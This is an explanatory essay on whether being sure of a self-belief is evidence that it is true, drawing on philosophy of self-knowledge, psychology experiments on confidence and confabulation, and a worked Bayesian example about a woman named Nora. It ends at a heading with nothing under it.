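# Is Being Sure of Who You Are Evidence That You Are Right?

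## Kinds of self-belief and how their accuracy is judged

A self-belief is a belief that a person holds about their own traits, abilities, motives, values, group membership or likely conduct. More broadly, the term also includes beliefs about one's current thoughts and feelings. People hold many self-beliefs with great certainty. Identity beliefs are the self-beliefs that people count as part of who they are. Philosophers have long asked how people come to know themselves, and psychologists have compared what people believe about themselves with what they do and with what others think of them. Both bodies of work bear on whether conviction, the sense of being sure that a self-belief is true, is good evidence that it is true.

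Being sure of something about yourself seems to settle whether it is true in some cases but not in others. Suppose one person says "I am in pain" and another says "I am an honest person", and both are entirely sure. It would be odd to tell the first person that they might be mistaken. Saying the same to the second is perhaps rude but not odd, because evidence such as a false expense claim might show that they are wrong.

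Beliefs about one's sensations differ from beliefs about one's character. Many philosophers hold that a sensation is exactly as it seems, so if it hurts, there is pain. Honesty is a pattern in what a person says and does over years. It includes lies the person has forgotten or never counted as lies, and what they would do under temptations they have yet to meet. Nobody can feel all of that at once, and a dishonest person can feel honest. Strictly speaking, even a belief about pain is justified by the pain itself, and the sureness that comes with it adds no evidence.

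### What would make a self-belief true

Psychologists have no agreed way to classify people's beliefs about themselves. Bukowski's (2019) encyclopedia entry, *Self-Knowledge*, lists more than a dozen domains, from memories and physical attributes to future performance. Six kinds are enough to examine how well certainty indicates accuracy, because they differ in what would make a belief true.

| Kind | Example | What would make it true |
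|---|---|---|
| Current state | "I am in pain" | The state itself, at the moment of speaking |
| Trait or ability | "I am honest"; "I am good at maths" | A pattern of conduct or performance over many occasions, usually relative to other people |
| Motive | "I gave the money out of kindness" | What in fact moved the person to act |
| Prediction | "I would never take a bribe" | What the person does, or would do, when the occasion comes |
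| Value or commitment | "Fairness matters more to me than money" | What the person endorses on reflection and gives other things up for |
| Group membership | "I am a Catholic" | Whatever the group requires: baptism, descent, a passport, practice, acceptance by other members |

Beliefs about one's own traits are the hardest to judge, since it is natural to think of traits as internal. The psychologist Simine Vazire pointed out in *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (National Humanities Center, 2010) that many aspects of personality are not internal. How funny someone is, or how well they lead, depends on their behaviour and on other people's reactions to it, whatever they think of themselves. Traits are also comparative. *This Examined Life* (Tenney, Vazire and Mehl, 2013) argues that being warm and friendly means being warmer and friendlier than the average person. Someone could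 therefore describe their own conduct perfectly and still get the trait wrong by misjudging everybody else's.

A belief about a motive is a belief about a cause, so a donor who claims to have given out of kindness is also denying, in effect, that the presence of onlookers was the main cause. Predictions can be hard to check because the deciding evidence may never arrive. Most people who are sure they would refuse a bribe are never offered one. Beliefs about values are hard to judge for a different reason, because some statements of a value express a commitment that the speaker then tries to live up to. Some beliefs about group membership, such as citizenship, are easy to check, but in other cases the members themselves dispute what counts as membership.

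The same sentence can also express different kinds of self-belief. "I love my brother" may report a warm feeling at this moment or a disposition that would have to last through a quarrel over an inheritance. A person asked about the disposition may look for the feeling instead, find it, and be sure they have the disposition.

### What privileged access covers

Philosophers usually use "self-knowledge" to mean knowledge of one's own mental states, such as what one is feeling, thinking, believing or wanting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003, last revised November 2026), most philosophers think people have privileged access to these states, meaning that this knowledge is especially secure and that people can get it by a method that works only on themselves. The traditional candidate for that method is introspection, which means attending to one's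 own thoughts and feelings.

Philosophers disagree about how secure people's beliefs about their own mental states are. A person is infallible about a mental state if they cannot be wrong in thinking that they are in it, and omniscient about it if being in it guarantees that they know they are. Few philosophers today, if any, claim that people are infallible or omniscient about all their mental states. The encyclopedia's counterexample is Kate, whose therapist tells her that she distrusts her mother. Kate believes this because she has faith in the therapist. In fact she trusts her mother, so she is wrong about her own attitude and unaware of the trust she has.

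Defenders of the view that people cannot be wrong about themselves can limit it to beliefs reached by introspection alone. Descartes did so, on the condition that people include in the judgement only what they are strictly aware of, which he thought very difficult, at least for sensations. The philosopher Crispin Wright objects even to this restricted claim, arguing that a person who could not possibly be wrong is not really applying a concept at all. Sydney Shoemaker defended a closer connection between some mental states and people's beliefs about them. He argued that for a rational creature with the right concepts, believing something consists in part in believing that one believes it. The most widely accepted position is the milder one that people can be wrong about their own minds, but that their beliefs about them are more secure than their other empirical beliefs, including those they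 form by looking at the world. A minority denies even this. Gilbert Ryle thought people's knowledge of themselves differed from their knowledge of others at most in degree, and mainly because each person is always present to observe their own behaviour.

First-person authority, a separate idea, is the presumption that listeners should accept what people say about their own minds. On one view, often traced to Wittgenstein, it rests on conventions about how people talk. Someone who replies "no, you don't" to "I believe it's raining" has ordinarily misunderstood how such remarks work. This convention could hold even if speakers had no special insight into their own minds. It also doesn't cover claims about character, since "no, you aren't" is an intelligible reply to "I'm an honest person".

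Almost all of this debate concerns mental states, and its strongest claims are about sensations such as pain. In the master's thesis *Self-beliefs and epistemic justification*, Mahhouk (2023) observes that philosophers have asked what justifies people's beliefs about their current mental states, but have assumed that beliefs about one's own personality can be treated like beliefs about the external world. Someone who is certain of being generous, and feels that nobody else could know better, is therefore applying a theory about sensations to a personality trait.

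### Transparency and self-interpretation

Two accounts of how people learn their own attitudes matter here, because they lead to different views of what a confident answer is worth.

In a passage published in 1982, Gareth Evans suggested that people find out what they believe by looking outward. Asked whether they think there will be a third world war, they consider armies and treaties, just as they would if asked whether there will be one. Philosophers call this the transparency method, because one looks through the belief to the thing it is about. Alex Byrne turned it into a rule of inference, which runs from a premise *p* to the conclusion "I believe that *p*". The rule is self-verifying, although it looks like bad logic because many things are true without anyone believing them. A person cannot reason from a premise without believing it, so anyone who follows the rule reaches a true conclusion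 about their own belief, even when *p* is unjustified.

A person who asks "do I believe that I am honest?" will answer by considering whether they are honest. This gives them very secure knowledge that they *believe* they are honest, but it adds no evidence that they are. Someone who confuses the two questions will mistake their certainty about what they believe for certainty that the belief is true.

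The method has critics even in its main application, to beliefs. Nishi Shah and David Velleman pointed out that a person asked what they believe about war may form a new belief by thinking about geopolitics, rather than report what they already believed. Others doubt that the method extends to desires, or to beliefs held with less than full confidence.

Krista Lawlor, Peter Carruthers and Quassim Cassam have defended different forms of the self-interpretation view, which holds that people learn many of their attitudes by inference. The argument is that wanting something consists at least partly in dispositions to act, reason and feel in certain ways, and people cannot observe a set of dispositions by looking inward. In Lawlor's example, Katherine is standing by her son's crib when she finds the words "have another" running through her head. They might express a longing or an idle daydream,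 so she imagines holding a newborn, notices that this makes her happy, and concludes that she wants another child. Carruthers goes further and proposes that people read their own minds with the same faculty they use to read others' minds, which evolved for social purposes and only later came to serve self-knowledge.

Critics such as Richard Moran object that someone who has to work out their own attitudes from evidence is alienated from them. On the self-interpretation view, people still have more evidence about themselves than others do, because they have inner speech, imagery and feelings to go on while others have only their behaviour, but they can misread that evidence.

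In *Self-Knowledge for Humans*, Cassam calls knowledge of one's own character, values, abilities and emotions "substantial" self-knowledge. He contrasts it with trivial self-knowledge, such as knowing that one believes one is wearing socks, and thinks philosophers have given the trivial kind too much attention. If Katherine has to infer that she wants a child, someone who wants to know whether they are brave has to make a longer inference, from evidence that goes well beyond what is in their head.

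### Whether people know why they did something

Beliefs about reasons and motives sit between current states and traits, and psychologists have tested them directly. The best-known test comes from Nisbett and Wilson, in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). Under the guise of a consumer survey, they asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. The pairs were identical. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when giving their reasons, and when the interviewers raised it, virtually everybody denied that it had played a part, usually with a worried look. (The finding was an accident. The researchers had been trying, without success, to influence shoppers with the smell of the garments.)

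Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when people explain their own judgements, they mostly do not observe the process behind them but pick a cause that sounds plausible, much as an onlooker would. Their claim is more careful than its reputation suggests. They granted that people have a great store of private knowledge, including their personal history, sensations, focus of attention and plans. They wondered why people are so bad at telling these private facts from mental processes to which they may have no access. They also predicted that people feel sure of an explanation when the candidate causes are few, noticeable and plausible, even if those causes had no influence. They offered this prediction as something to test, and supported it by appealing to the reader's own introspection.

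The researchers themselves listed weaknesses in the stocking study. Position may have been only one of several causes, in which case a shopper who named another was not wrong. Some shoppers may also have denied the effect to avoid looking silly. *Stranger than Fiction*, an article on confabulation (the sincere giving of ill-grounded explanations), adds two possibilities. Being on the right may have made a pair look brighter, so a shopper who cited brightness would have been mistaken about the stockings but correct about the reason for the choice. Or shoppers may have heard "why?" as a request to justify the choice and never tried to report its causes. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises a more general objection: a person can introspect the process of deciding without being able to introspect what triggered it, and the study bears only on knowledge of the trigger.

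Wilson later narrowed the claim. In his 2002 book, *Strangers to Ourselves*, he wrote that people do have privileged access to the causes of their responses when those responses come from the conscious self, and that the 1977 argument "was wrong about such cases". This is a large concession, but it gives a shopper no way to tell whether a particular choice was conscious in this sense. Wilson still did not think the inside view was worth a great deal. In a lecture covered by the Association for Psychological Science's *To Know Thyself, Turn to Science*, he described students who judged how strongly things like sleep and the weather predicted their own moods. Their judgments were somewhat accurate, but other students who guessed the average relationship between these things and mood gave much the same answers.

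A newer experiment found introspection to be far more accurate. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent, or pairs of films, each described by nine attributes such as size or quality of plot. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights a computational model recovered from the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Decision scientists who read a description of the homes task had predicted 0.44. To test whether participants were just inferring the weights from their own choices, the researchers showed those choices to observers and paid them to estimate the weights accurately, but the observers did clearly worse than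 the participants.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Nisbett and Wilson had said that people's reports would be accurate when the real influences were easy to notice and were plausible causes, and a list of nine sensible attributes meets that condition very well. The participants also knew from the start that they should watch how they chose. Still, the observers had the same list and the same choices, so the choosers' greater accuracy suggests that they had some first-hand knowledge. Accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and people's scores on questionnaires about their own reflection and insight did not predict who was accurate. This smaller result is the most relevant to the worth of conviction, because it shows that people can feel they have insight into their choices without having it.

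### How psychologists judge accuracy

A self-belief is accurate to the extent that it matches what the person is like. To measure accuracy, researchers need evidence of what the person is like that does not depend on the belief itself. Bukowski says that no perfect criterion exists. Researchers usually use other people's impressions, behaviour, and test scores or official records.

The easiest way to check a self-belief is to ask informants, people who know the person and rate them for the study. Using several informants can average out their individual biases. But informants see only part of a person's life, and the participant usually picks them. Tenney and colleagues asked students to nominate a parent, a closest friend and a romantic partner, and found that most of these informants reported good relationships with the student. Disagreement between self-ratings and informants' ratings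 is also hard to interpret. A woman who rates herself higher than her friends rate her may be flattering herself, or she may think well of everybody.

Recorded behaviour provides a check on self-belief that does not rely on opinion. In the same study, 80 undergraduates first rated how much they did various everyday things, such as laughing, talking or watching television, compared with the average person. They then wore a small recorder for four days. It captured 30 seconds of sound every twelve and a half minutes, and the wearers could not tell when it was on. Coders listened to about 300 clips per student and counted the behaviours. This is the closest the field has come to a neutral measure, but it covered only 17 behaviours that a microphone picks up reliably. The recordings also ranked each student against the other students in the sample, while the students had compared themselves with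 "the average person", whoever they took that to be. Finally, recordings can show that someone talks a lot but not whether what they say is true, so they mostly cannot test the belief "I am honest".

Beliefs about abilities can be checked against tests and records. A maths exam measures mathematical ability better than the candidate's opinion or a parent's, though it samples one kind of problem on one day. Kindness and courage have no equivalent exam. People's predictions about their own behaviour can be checked against what they later do, but only if the occasion arises.

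To test a belief about motives, a researcher usually has to manipulate the cause, as happened by luck with the stockings. Such an experiment can show that position swayed the shoppers as a group, but it can't identify the woman who would have chosen the right-hand pair anyway. For current states, by contrast, the individual's report is nearly all the evidence there is. A brain scan can indicate pain only because researchers have already matched scans to what people said they felt, so using a scan to check introspection still relies partly on introspection. Alvin Goldman called this the problem of calibration. Outsiders therefore have the least evidence for checking the beliefs whose certainty most deserves trust.

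### The 2026 consensus statement

For *A Consensus Statement on self-knowledge conceptualization, measurement, outcomes and changeability*, Thielmann, Back and colleagues (2026) asked seventeen psychologists what they think the evidence supports. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions in structured rounds and work towards agreement. The panel answered an open-ended survey, rated the themes that emerged in a second survey, met in person for three days, and completed a final survey on the revised themes. The organisers registered their plan in advance.

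The panel defined self-knowledge as the degree to which people accurately perceive what they are like, in both their lasting characteristics and their passing states. It covers personality, abilities, moods, motives, preferences, physical appearance and behaviour. This is much broader than the philosophers' definition, and it judges all self-knowledge by its accuracy, giving no special standing to what people find by looking inward. The experts also agreed that more self-knowledge is not always better for a person, and that people can improve it in principle but seldom find it easy. They named measurement as a central challenge. *How Well Do People Know Themselves* (2026), a summary from Thielmann's own Max Planck Institute, adds that the panel stressed how thin the evidence still is in some areas, so the panel's statement is best read as informed professional judgement.

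Its most useful conclusion for this question is that self-knowledge is largely specific to a domain. Someone who judges their own mathematical skill correctly may have little idea how they will behave in a heated argument. There was less agreement on whether a general factor also makes some people better at knowing themselves in every domain, and on whether the same processes are at work in different domains. If there were a strong general factor, being right about the self-beliefs that others can check would be some reason to trust a person's self-beliefs that nobody can check. Without one, a person's accuracy about their mathematical skill is no reason to trust their certainty about their honesty.

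## What conviction about oneself consists of and where it comes from

Nora is sure that she is a good listener. Psychologists call this kind of conviction certainty. *Self-certainty* (DeMarree, Petty and Briñol, 2007), a review that applies research on attitudes to beliefs about oneself, treats certainty as a form of metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. Researchers usually measure it by asking people how far they agree with statements such as "I am certain of my standing on the trait of intelligence". People can be as certain of a fault, or of being average, as they are of a strength.

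Certainty is a judgement about a belief, so it has causes of its own. How strongly Nora's certainty supports her belief that she is a good listener depends on whether the same causes would have made her certain even if she were a poor one.

### Certainty and importance

Being sure of a self-belief is different from caring whether it is true. A man may be certain that he can't sing and not mind, while a new father may badly want to be patient with his children and have no idea yet whether he is.

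In *On Confidence and Consequence* (1991), the psychologist Brett Pelham studied where the certainty and importance of people's self-beliefs come from. In the first three of his four studies, certainty was associated with informational factors, meaning the information people had about themselves, while importance was associated with emotional and motivational factors, meaning what they felt and wanted. Pelham called both certainty and importance "investment" in a belief. In this report, "investment" refers only to importance, in the sense of having a stake in the belief being true.

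*From repetition to conviction* (Holland, Verplanken and van Knippenberg, 2003) reports an experiment in which people expressed their attitudes either repeatedly or only once. Those who repeated their attitudes became more certain of them, but the attitudes became no more important to them and no more central to their values or sense of self.

Certainty and importance are harder to separate outside the laboratory, because people are often surest of the things they care most about. Much of what makes people sure of a belief about themselves has no bearing on whether it is true. So even if certainty goes with information, as Pelham's result suggests, the self-beliefs people are surest of may not be the best informed.

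### Clarity, self-esteem and extremity

Three other measures are easy to confuse with certainty about a particular belief. One is self-concept clarity, which describes a person's view of themselves as a whole. Jennifer Campbell and colleagues defined it in 1996 as the extent to which people's beliefs about themselves are clear, confident, consistent with each other, and stable over time. They noted that a clear self-concept is not necessarily accurate. Someone who has held the same clear but mistaken view of themselves for thirty years would score high. Nora could be sure about her listening but confused about nearly everything else about herself.

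Self-esteem is how favourably people evaluate themselves. Research on clarity grew out of the observation that people with low self-esteem seemed less sure of what they were like. In a 1990 study, Campbell had people rate themselves on fifteen traits and say how certain they were of each rating. People with low self-esteem were less certain, and their ratings were closer to the middle of the scale.

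*Structure and Validity of Self-Concept Clarity Measures* (DeMarree and Bobrowski, 2017) reports how these measures correlated in a sample of 347 people. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

| | Clarity questionnaire | Certainty about traits | Extremity of self-ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty about traits | 0.19 | | |
| Extremity of self-ratings | 0.08 | 0.51 | |
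| Self-esteem | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.15 |

Scores on the clarity questionnaire were much more closely related to self-esteem than to certainty about particular traits. The correlation between clarity and certainty was 0.19, so they shared less than 4% of their variation. People who report a clear sense of who they are may therefore be partly reporting that they like themselves.

Extremity is the hardest of the three to separate from certainty. They are distinct, since a runner who has timed herself over fifty races can be entirely sure that she is average, but they correlated at 0.51 and formed a single factor in a further statistical analysis. Some of the same things may also increase both. *Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Extremity* (Downing, Judd and Brauer, 1992) found that people's attitudes became more extreme when they repeatedly judged whether they were for or against something.

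An older method tries to measure certainty without asking about it. People place themselves on a percentile scale, then give the lowest and highest positions they think plausible. Nora might say that she listens better than 80% of people, and that the true figure can't be below 70% or above 90%. The method assumes that surer people give narrower ranges. In DeMarree and Bobrowski's sample, though, the width of people's ranges had almost no relationship with how certain they said they were (a correlation of 0.04). Both methods also pick up habits of answering unrelated to certainty, which would weaken the correlation, but it was still negligible when the researchers allowed for this. People who say they are certain are apparently no more willing than others to rule out being wrong by 10 or 20 percentile points.

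### How much people know and how well it fits together

The psychologist Koriat (2012) distinguishes three accounts of where confidence comes from. In the direct-access account, people detect the strength of a stored memory directly. Rationalist philosophers held a similar view of mathematical truths, which they considered self-evidently certain. In the information-based account, people infer how confident to be from the content of what they can bring to mind. In the experience-based account, they infer it from how the answer comes to mind, such as how quickly. Rucker and colleagues (2014) similarly propose that people infer their certainty about an attitude from a limited set of appraisals.

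How well Nora listens depends partly on what other people were trying to tell her, and she has no stored record of that. Her certainty would be very good evidence if she had direct access to how well she listens, but she has to infer how sure to be.

The inference from being sure to being right is most defensible when the certainty comes from information. DeMarree and colleagues imagine two students who both average a B minus, one with steady grades and the other with grades that swing between good and bad. The students might rate their intelligence equally, but the researchers would expect the first to be surer. This seems reasonable, because steady grades predict the next grade better than erratic ones. A long and consistent record of *relevant* evidence would be unlikely if the belief were false.

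People also become surer when they get irrelevant information. *On the Genesis of Confidence* (Gill, Swann and Silvera, 1998) showed this in a series of experiments on impressions of other people. In the first, students watched a taped interview with a stranger and then predicted how the stranger had answered questionnaires about their abilities and sexual history. Some heard only about the stranger's degree subject, career plans and home town, while others also heard the stranger respond to fifteen statements about behaviour and attitudes. The researchers told some students in advance which qualities they would be judging, so that those students could organise what they heard.

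Students who had both the extra information and a way of organising it were more confident than the rest but no more accurate. Their ratings were also no more extreme, so the added confidence did not come from stronger opinions. In a separate comparison, students said what the stranger was "really like", and the extra information raised average confidence from 51% to 70%, again without improving accuracy. Organisation matters because many unconnected facts can make a question harder to answer. Gill and colleagues therefore traced confidence to what they called the *richness* of an impression, meaning plenty of well-connected information.

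Another of their experiments varied how relevant the information was. Students read about a woman called Lisa and rated how kind she was. Some then learned that she enjoyed renting old films and mysteries with her friends, along with similar details that independent judges had rated as uninformative about her kindness. These students still became more confident in their ratings of her kindness. Relevant facts raised confidence more, and plainly irrelevant ones, such as that Lisa lived near the campus, did not raise it. So people do disregard some irrelevant information, but they become more confident when they learn anything that seems to reveal a person's character.

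The groups in these experiments were small, so the researchers could have missed a modest gain in accuracy. In the second experiment, richer impressions were more accurate about abilities and less accurate about sexual history under one scoring method. Gill and colleagues also judged accuracy by the strangers' own answers, so a student who correctly doubted a stranger's flattering self-description would have lost points. The experiments show that information can raise confidence without improving accuracy, but they don't show that information never helps.

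Applying this to beliefs about oneself takes a further step, but people do have a lot of information about themselves, and many have spent years organising it. Nora remembers hundreds of conversations, and she remembers sitting quietly while friends talked and being interested in what they said. Both feel relevant, but people can sit quietly and feel interested while missing the point. She also can't remember what she failed to take in, and more memories of the same kind won't fill that gap. A poor listener could have just as many memories as Nora, organised just as well.

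Recalling a few examples of a trait may be enough to affect how sure a person is of herself. In a 1993 experiment described by DeMarree and colleagues, Setterlund and Niedenthal asked some people to write about three occasions on which they had shown a trait they considered their own, and others to write about three occasions on which they had shown the opposite of such a trait. The first group then preferred restaurants whose typical customers resembled them, while the second group did not. The researchers attributed this difference to certainty, which they measured only indirectly. The second group's task also suggests that three examples prove little, since most people can recall three occasions on which they listened well and three on which they didn't.

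### Thinking hard and answering easily

People are usually surer of views they have thought about carefully. Barden and Petty found that this certainty comes from *believing* that one has thought a lot. According to DeMarree and colleagues' summary, they held the actual amount of thinking constant while people's impression of it varied, and certainty followed the impression. The impression of having weighed both sides can also raise certainty. Nora once spent a weekend on a communication course, reflecting on how she listens, and came away surer than before. She would have felt just as much that she had looked into the question if she had reached the wrong answer.

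Dwelling on oneself can also make people less certain, if they keep turning over the same thoughts without reaching a conclusion. DeMarree and colleagues associate this kind of rumination with doubt and low mood. Losing certainty this way is no better a guide to the truth than gaining it from feeling thoughtful. An excellent listener who lies awake replaying a conversation, for example, may come to doubt herself for no good reason.

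Repetition makes an answer come to mind more easily, and people take the ease as a sign that the answer is right. A statistical analysis in Holland and colleagues' experiment suggested that this ease explained why repeating an attitude made people more certain of it. Gill and colleagues produced ease without repetition by having students spend five minutes defining either "ambition" or "intelligence" in what the students thought was an unrelated study. The students then watched a tape of a man and rated his personality. They were more confident in rating the trait they had defined than the other one, even though defining it had given them no information about the man.

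Repetition can also reduce confidence. Briñol and Petty found this effect in people who repeatedly wrote down the same thoughts about a persuasive message: they became less confident in those thoughts. The effect may depend on what a person repeats and how they interpret the repetition.

Briñol and Petty also asked participants to list three good or three bad qualities they would bring to a job, writing with either their usual hand or the other one. Among those who used their usual hand, people who listed good qualities thought better of themselves afterwards than people who listed bad ones. Among those who used the other hand, it made no difference which they listed. The researchers had expected shaky handwriting to make people doubt what they had written, though it is no evidence about whether someone would make a good employee. Their analysis indicated that changes in certainty explained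 the result.

The ease with which a belief comes to mind may be some evidence that it is true, because a fact that experience has confirmed many times usually comes to mind quickly. But Nora has described herself as a good listener in job interviews and on dating profiles for fifteen years, so the phrase would come to her just as quickly if she had been wrong the first time.

### Agreement from others and a habit of certainty

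Other people's agreement can give Nora evidence that doesn't come from her own mind. DeMarree and colleagues expect people to become surer of a self-belief when others treat them as if it were true, though they offer this as an extension of work on attitudes and cite no experiment that tests it directly. If Nora were a poor listener, at least some of the people she talks to could notice. Agreement is therefore potentially the most informative of the sources, provided that the people who notice would tell her.

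Friends often wouldn't tell Nora if she were a poor listener. A friend who feels unheard may start confiding in someone else without explaining why, leaving Nora with friends who are satisfied or polite. She may also have chosen friends who agree with her, since people who are certain of a belief about themselves tend to seek out company that confirms it. And if ten friends have all heard Nora call herself a good listener, their opinions aren't independent. If she were wrong, she would be less likely to find agreement among people who formed their own views and had nothing to lose by disagreeing.

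Some of Nora's certainty may come from a general tendency to be certain, rather than from anything about listening. *Documenting Individual Differences in the Propensity to Hold Attitudes With Certainty* (DeMarree, Petty and colleagues, 2020) tested whether some people are more certain than others in general. The researchers asked people about their attitudes to a range of unrelated things and how certain they were of each. In five studies with 106,050 participants in total, certainty about some attitudes predicted certainty about others, including attitudes people had only just formed. The tendency was fairly stable over time. It was related to confidence in other kinds of judgement, such as answers to general-knowledge questions, but distinct from it. One study used responses to a confidence quiz on a popular book's website, and people who take such quizzes may not be typical. The studies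 also measured certainty about attitudes rather than self-beliefs. The tendency plausibly extends to self-beliefs, but these studies did not test that.

If Nora is sure of most of her opinions, that habit would make her sure about her listening whether or not she listened well. Passing moods can have a similar effect. Experiments that DeMarree and colleagues cite found that making people feel happy or powerful could make them more certain of whatever they were thinking about.

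Doubt about one thing can make people more certain about another. In *Compensatory Conviction in the face of uncertainty* (2001), McGregor, Zanna and colleagues made people feel uncertain about a dilemma in their own lives and found that they then expressed stronger convictions about social issues. The dilemma gave them no new information about those issues. DeMarree and colleagues suggest that a threat to one self-belief might similarly make people surer of an unrelated one. If so, Nora might be surest about her listening in the week after a bad review at work. This also qualifies Pelham's division, since a motive produces the certainty here without any information.

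### Koriat's self-consistency model

Koriat's self-consistency model explains how considerations of such different kinds could produce one feeling of being sure. Suppose someone has to choose between two answers. They recall a few considerations, one after another, each favouring one answer or the other, and choose the answer that most of them favour. The more consistently the considerations favour that answer, the more confident the person feels and the faster they decide, which is one reason why ease and confidence go together.

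Koriat expressed the idea with an index, 1 − √(*pq*), where *p* is the share of considerations that favour the chosen answer and *q* is the share that favour the other. It runs from 0.5, when the considerations are evenly split, to 1, when they all agree. With seven considerations, a split of seven to none gives 1, six to one gives about 0.65, and four to three gives 0.51. The index represents the consistency behind a feeling of confidence, not the probability that the answer is correct.

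This process doesn't check the answer against the world, so confidence will go with accuracy when most of the considerations a person can draw on point to the truth, and will mislead when most of them point away from it. Koriat found that people who gave the most common answer to a general-knowledge question were more confident than those who didn't, whether that answer was right or wrong. For example, someone asked whether the capital of Australia is Sydney or Canberra may think of the opera house, the harbour, the Olympics and the size of the city, all of which bring to mind Sydney, the wrong answer.

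Suppose Nora asks herself whether she is a good listener. She thinks of how friends confide in her, that she rarely interrupts, that she finds people interesting, that a colleague once thanked her for listening, that she has thought hard about how she listens, and that she has always been like this. She also remembers her sister saying "you never listen". With six considerations in favor and one against, she is fairly sure that she is a good listener. This simple form of the model counts every consideration equally, even though "I have always been like this" mostly restates the original belief and her sister has known her for forty years. If people had voiced two complaints they kept to themselves, and these had come to mind in place of two of the six, the split would have been four to three and she would hardly have been sure at all.

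The model was built for choices between two answers, so applying it to a trait that comes in degrees is an extrapolation. It also leaves out how sure a person tends to be in general. As DeMarree and colleagues point out, Koriat put each participant's confidence ratings on a common scale, which removed the differences between people in that tendency. The model can explain why Nora is surer of her listening than of her punctuality, but not why she is surer than her sister about almost everything.

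## When being sure counts as evidence

Nora's certainty is evidence that she is a good listener only if good listeners are more often sure that they listen well than poor listeners are. If poor listeners were sure just as often, her friends could learn nothing about her listening from her certainty.

A cough is a sign of flu because people with flu cough more often than people without it. The likelihood ratio expresses this comparison as the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. For conviction about a trait, it is the share of people with the trait who are sure they have it, divided by the share of people without the trait who are sure they have it. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 means conviction is not evidence either way.

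How probable the claim ends up also depends on how probable it was to begin with. Bayes' rule combines the two, and it is simplest in terms of odds, where a probability of 80% becomes odds of 4 to 1:

*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

Suppose half of all people are good listeners, so the odds of being one start at 1 to 1. Suppose also that evidence, such as memories of how conversations went, makes 60% of good listeners and 10% of poor listeners sure that they are good listeners. The likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 10, or 6, so someone who is sure has 6 to 1 odds of being right, a probability of 86%. These figures are only illustrative, and real ones have to come from studies that compare people's certainty with their accuracy.

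### Adding a wish

Most people would like to be good listeners, and psychologists have found that wishes can shape what people believe about themselves. Suppose this wish makes 75% of people sure that they are good listeners, regardless of how well they listen or what evidence they have.

Evidence alone left 40% of good listeners and 90% of poor listeners unsure. If three quarters of the unsure people in each group become sure because of the wish, 90% of good listeners and 77.5% of poor listeners are now sure. The likelihood ratio falls to 90 ÷ 77.5, or 1.16, so someone who is sure has a 54% chance of being a good listener, barely above the 50% we would assume if we knew nothing about them.

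The wish hasn't made anyone's evidence worse. Out of 1,000 good and 1,000 poor listeners, evidence still convinces 600 good ones and 100 poor ones, and 86% of those 700 are right. But the wish makes another 300 good listeners and 675 poor ones sure as well. It would do Nora no harm if she could tell from the feeling whether her certainty came from evidence or from the wish, but the two may feel just the same.

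Doubt, meaning not being sure, is as strong evidence after the wish as it was before. Before the wish, 40% of good listeners and 90% of poor ones were unsure, a ratio of 0.44. Afterwards, 10% and 22.5% are unsure, and the ratio is still 0.44 because the wish removed the same proportion of doubters from both groups. A doubter has a 31% chance of being a good listener either way. But doubters fall from 65% of people to about 16%, so fewer people have an informative state of mind.

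Wanting to have a trait can also make conviction evidence against having it, if the wish has a stronger effect on people who lack the trait. Someone who keeps hearing that they never listen may be especially keen to believe that they do. Suppose the wish alone convinces 90% of poor listeners but only 50% of good ones. Then 91% of poor listeners and 80% of good ones are sure they listen well, and a sure person has a 47% chance of being a good listener.

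| | Good listeners who are sure | Poor listeners who are sure | Ratio for being sure | Chance that a sure person listens well | Ratio for not being sure | Chance that a doubter listens well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence alone | 60% | 10% | 6 | 86% | 0.44 | 31% |
| Wish works equally on everyone | 90% | 77.5% | 1.16 | 54% | 0.44 | 31% |
| Wish works more on poor listeners | 80% | 91% | 0.88 | 47% | 2.22 | 69% |

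In the last row, doubt is evidence that someone is a good listener. Half of all people are good listeners, so if fewer than half of those who are sure are good listeners, more than half of those who doubt must be. But this happens only when the wish is much more likely to convince poor listeners than good ones. If it convinces 50% of good listeners, it has to convince more than 78% of poor ones before the ratio drops below 1.

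### When the assumptions fail

The main example assumes that the wish has the same effect whatever the evidence. In reality its effect may be more limited, since people can convince themselves more easily when the evidence is mixed. Suppose that 60% of good listeners and 10% of poor ones have clearly favourable evidence, 30% of each have mixed evidence, and the rest have clearly unfavourable evidence. If the wish convinces everyone whose evidence is mixed and nobody whose evidence is unfavourable, 90% of good listeners and 40% of poor ones will be sure. The ratio for being sure is then 2.25, so being sure keeps some of its value as evidence. Doubt becomes stronger evidence than it was before, because the only people who still doubt are those with unfavourable evidence, and their chance of being good listeners is 14%.

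The example also assumes that people want the belief to be true. Some people want to keep a low opinion of themselves, perhaps because it excuses them from trying or because they think it would be vain to think better of themselves. Suppose a motive like this stops 75% of the people whose evidence would otherwise have made them sure. That leaves 15% of good listeners and 2.5% of poor ones sure, and the ratio is still 6. But the ratio for not being sure rises from 0.44 to 0.87, which makes doubt almost worthless as evidence. If someone like this says that they are good at something, they are probably right. So the asymmetry between conviction and doubt depends on what people want to believe, and an attitude remains informative when it goes against that wish.

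The same ratios imply different probabilities if the base rate (how common the trait is) changes. If only one person in ten had the trait, a ratio of 6 would raise the probability of having it from 10% to 40%, and a ratio of 1.16 would raise it to 11%. A person can therefore have quite good evidence that they have a rare talent and still probably be wrong.

These ratios show how strong conviction is as evidence for someone who can't see the reasons behind it. Nora can see at least some of her reasons. Once she has taken account of her memories of conversations, she shouldn't count her certainty as another reason, because those memories produced it. The example also assumes that believing in the trait doesn't help to create it. If being sure that she listens well made Nora listen better, conviction would become a better guide than these ratios suggest.

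### Three men who were each sure of being Christ

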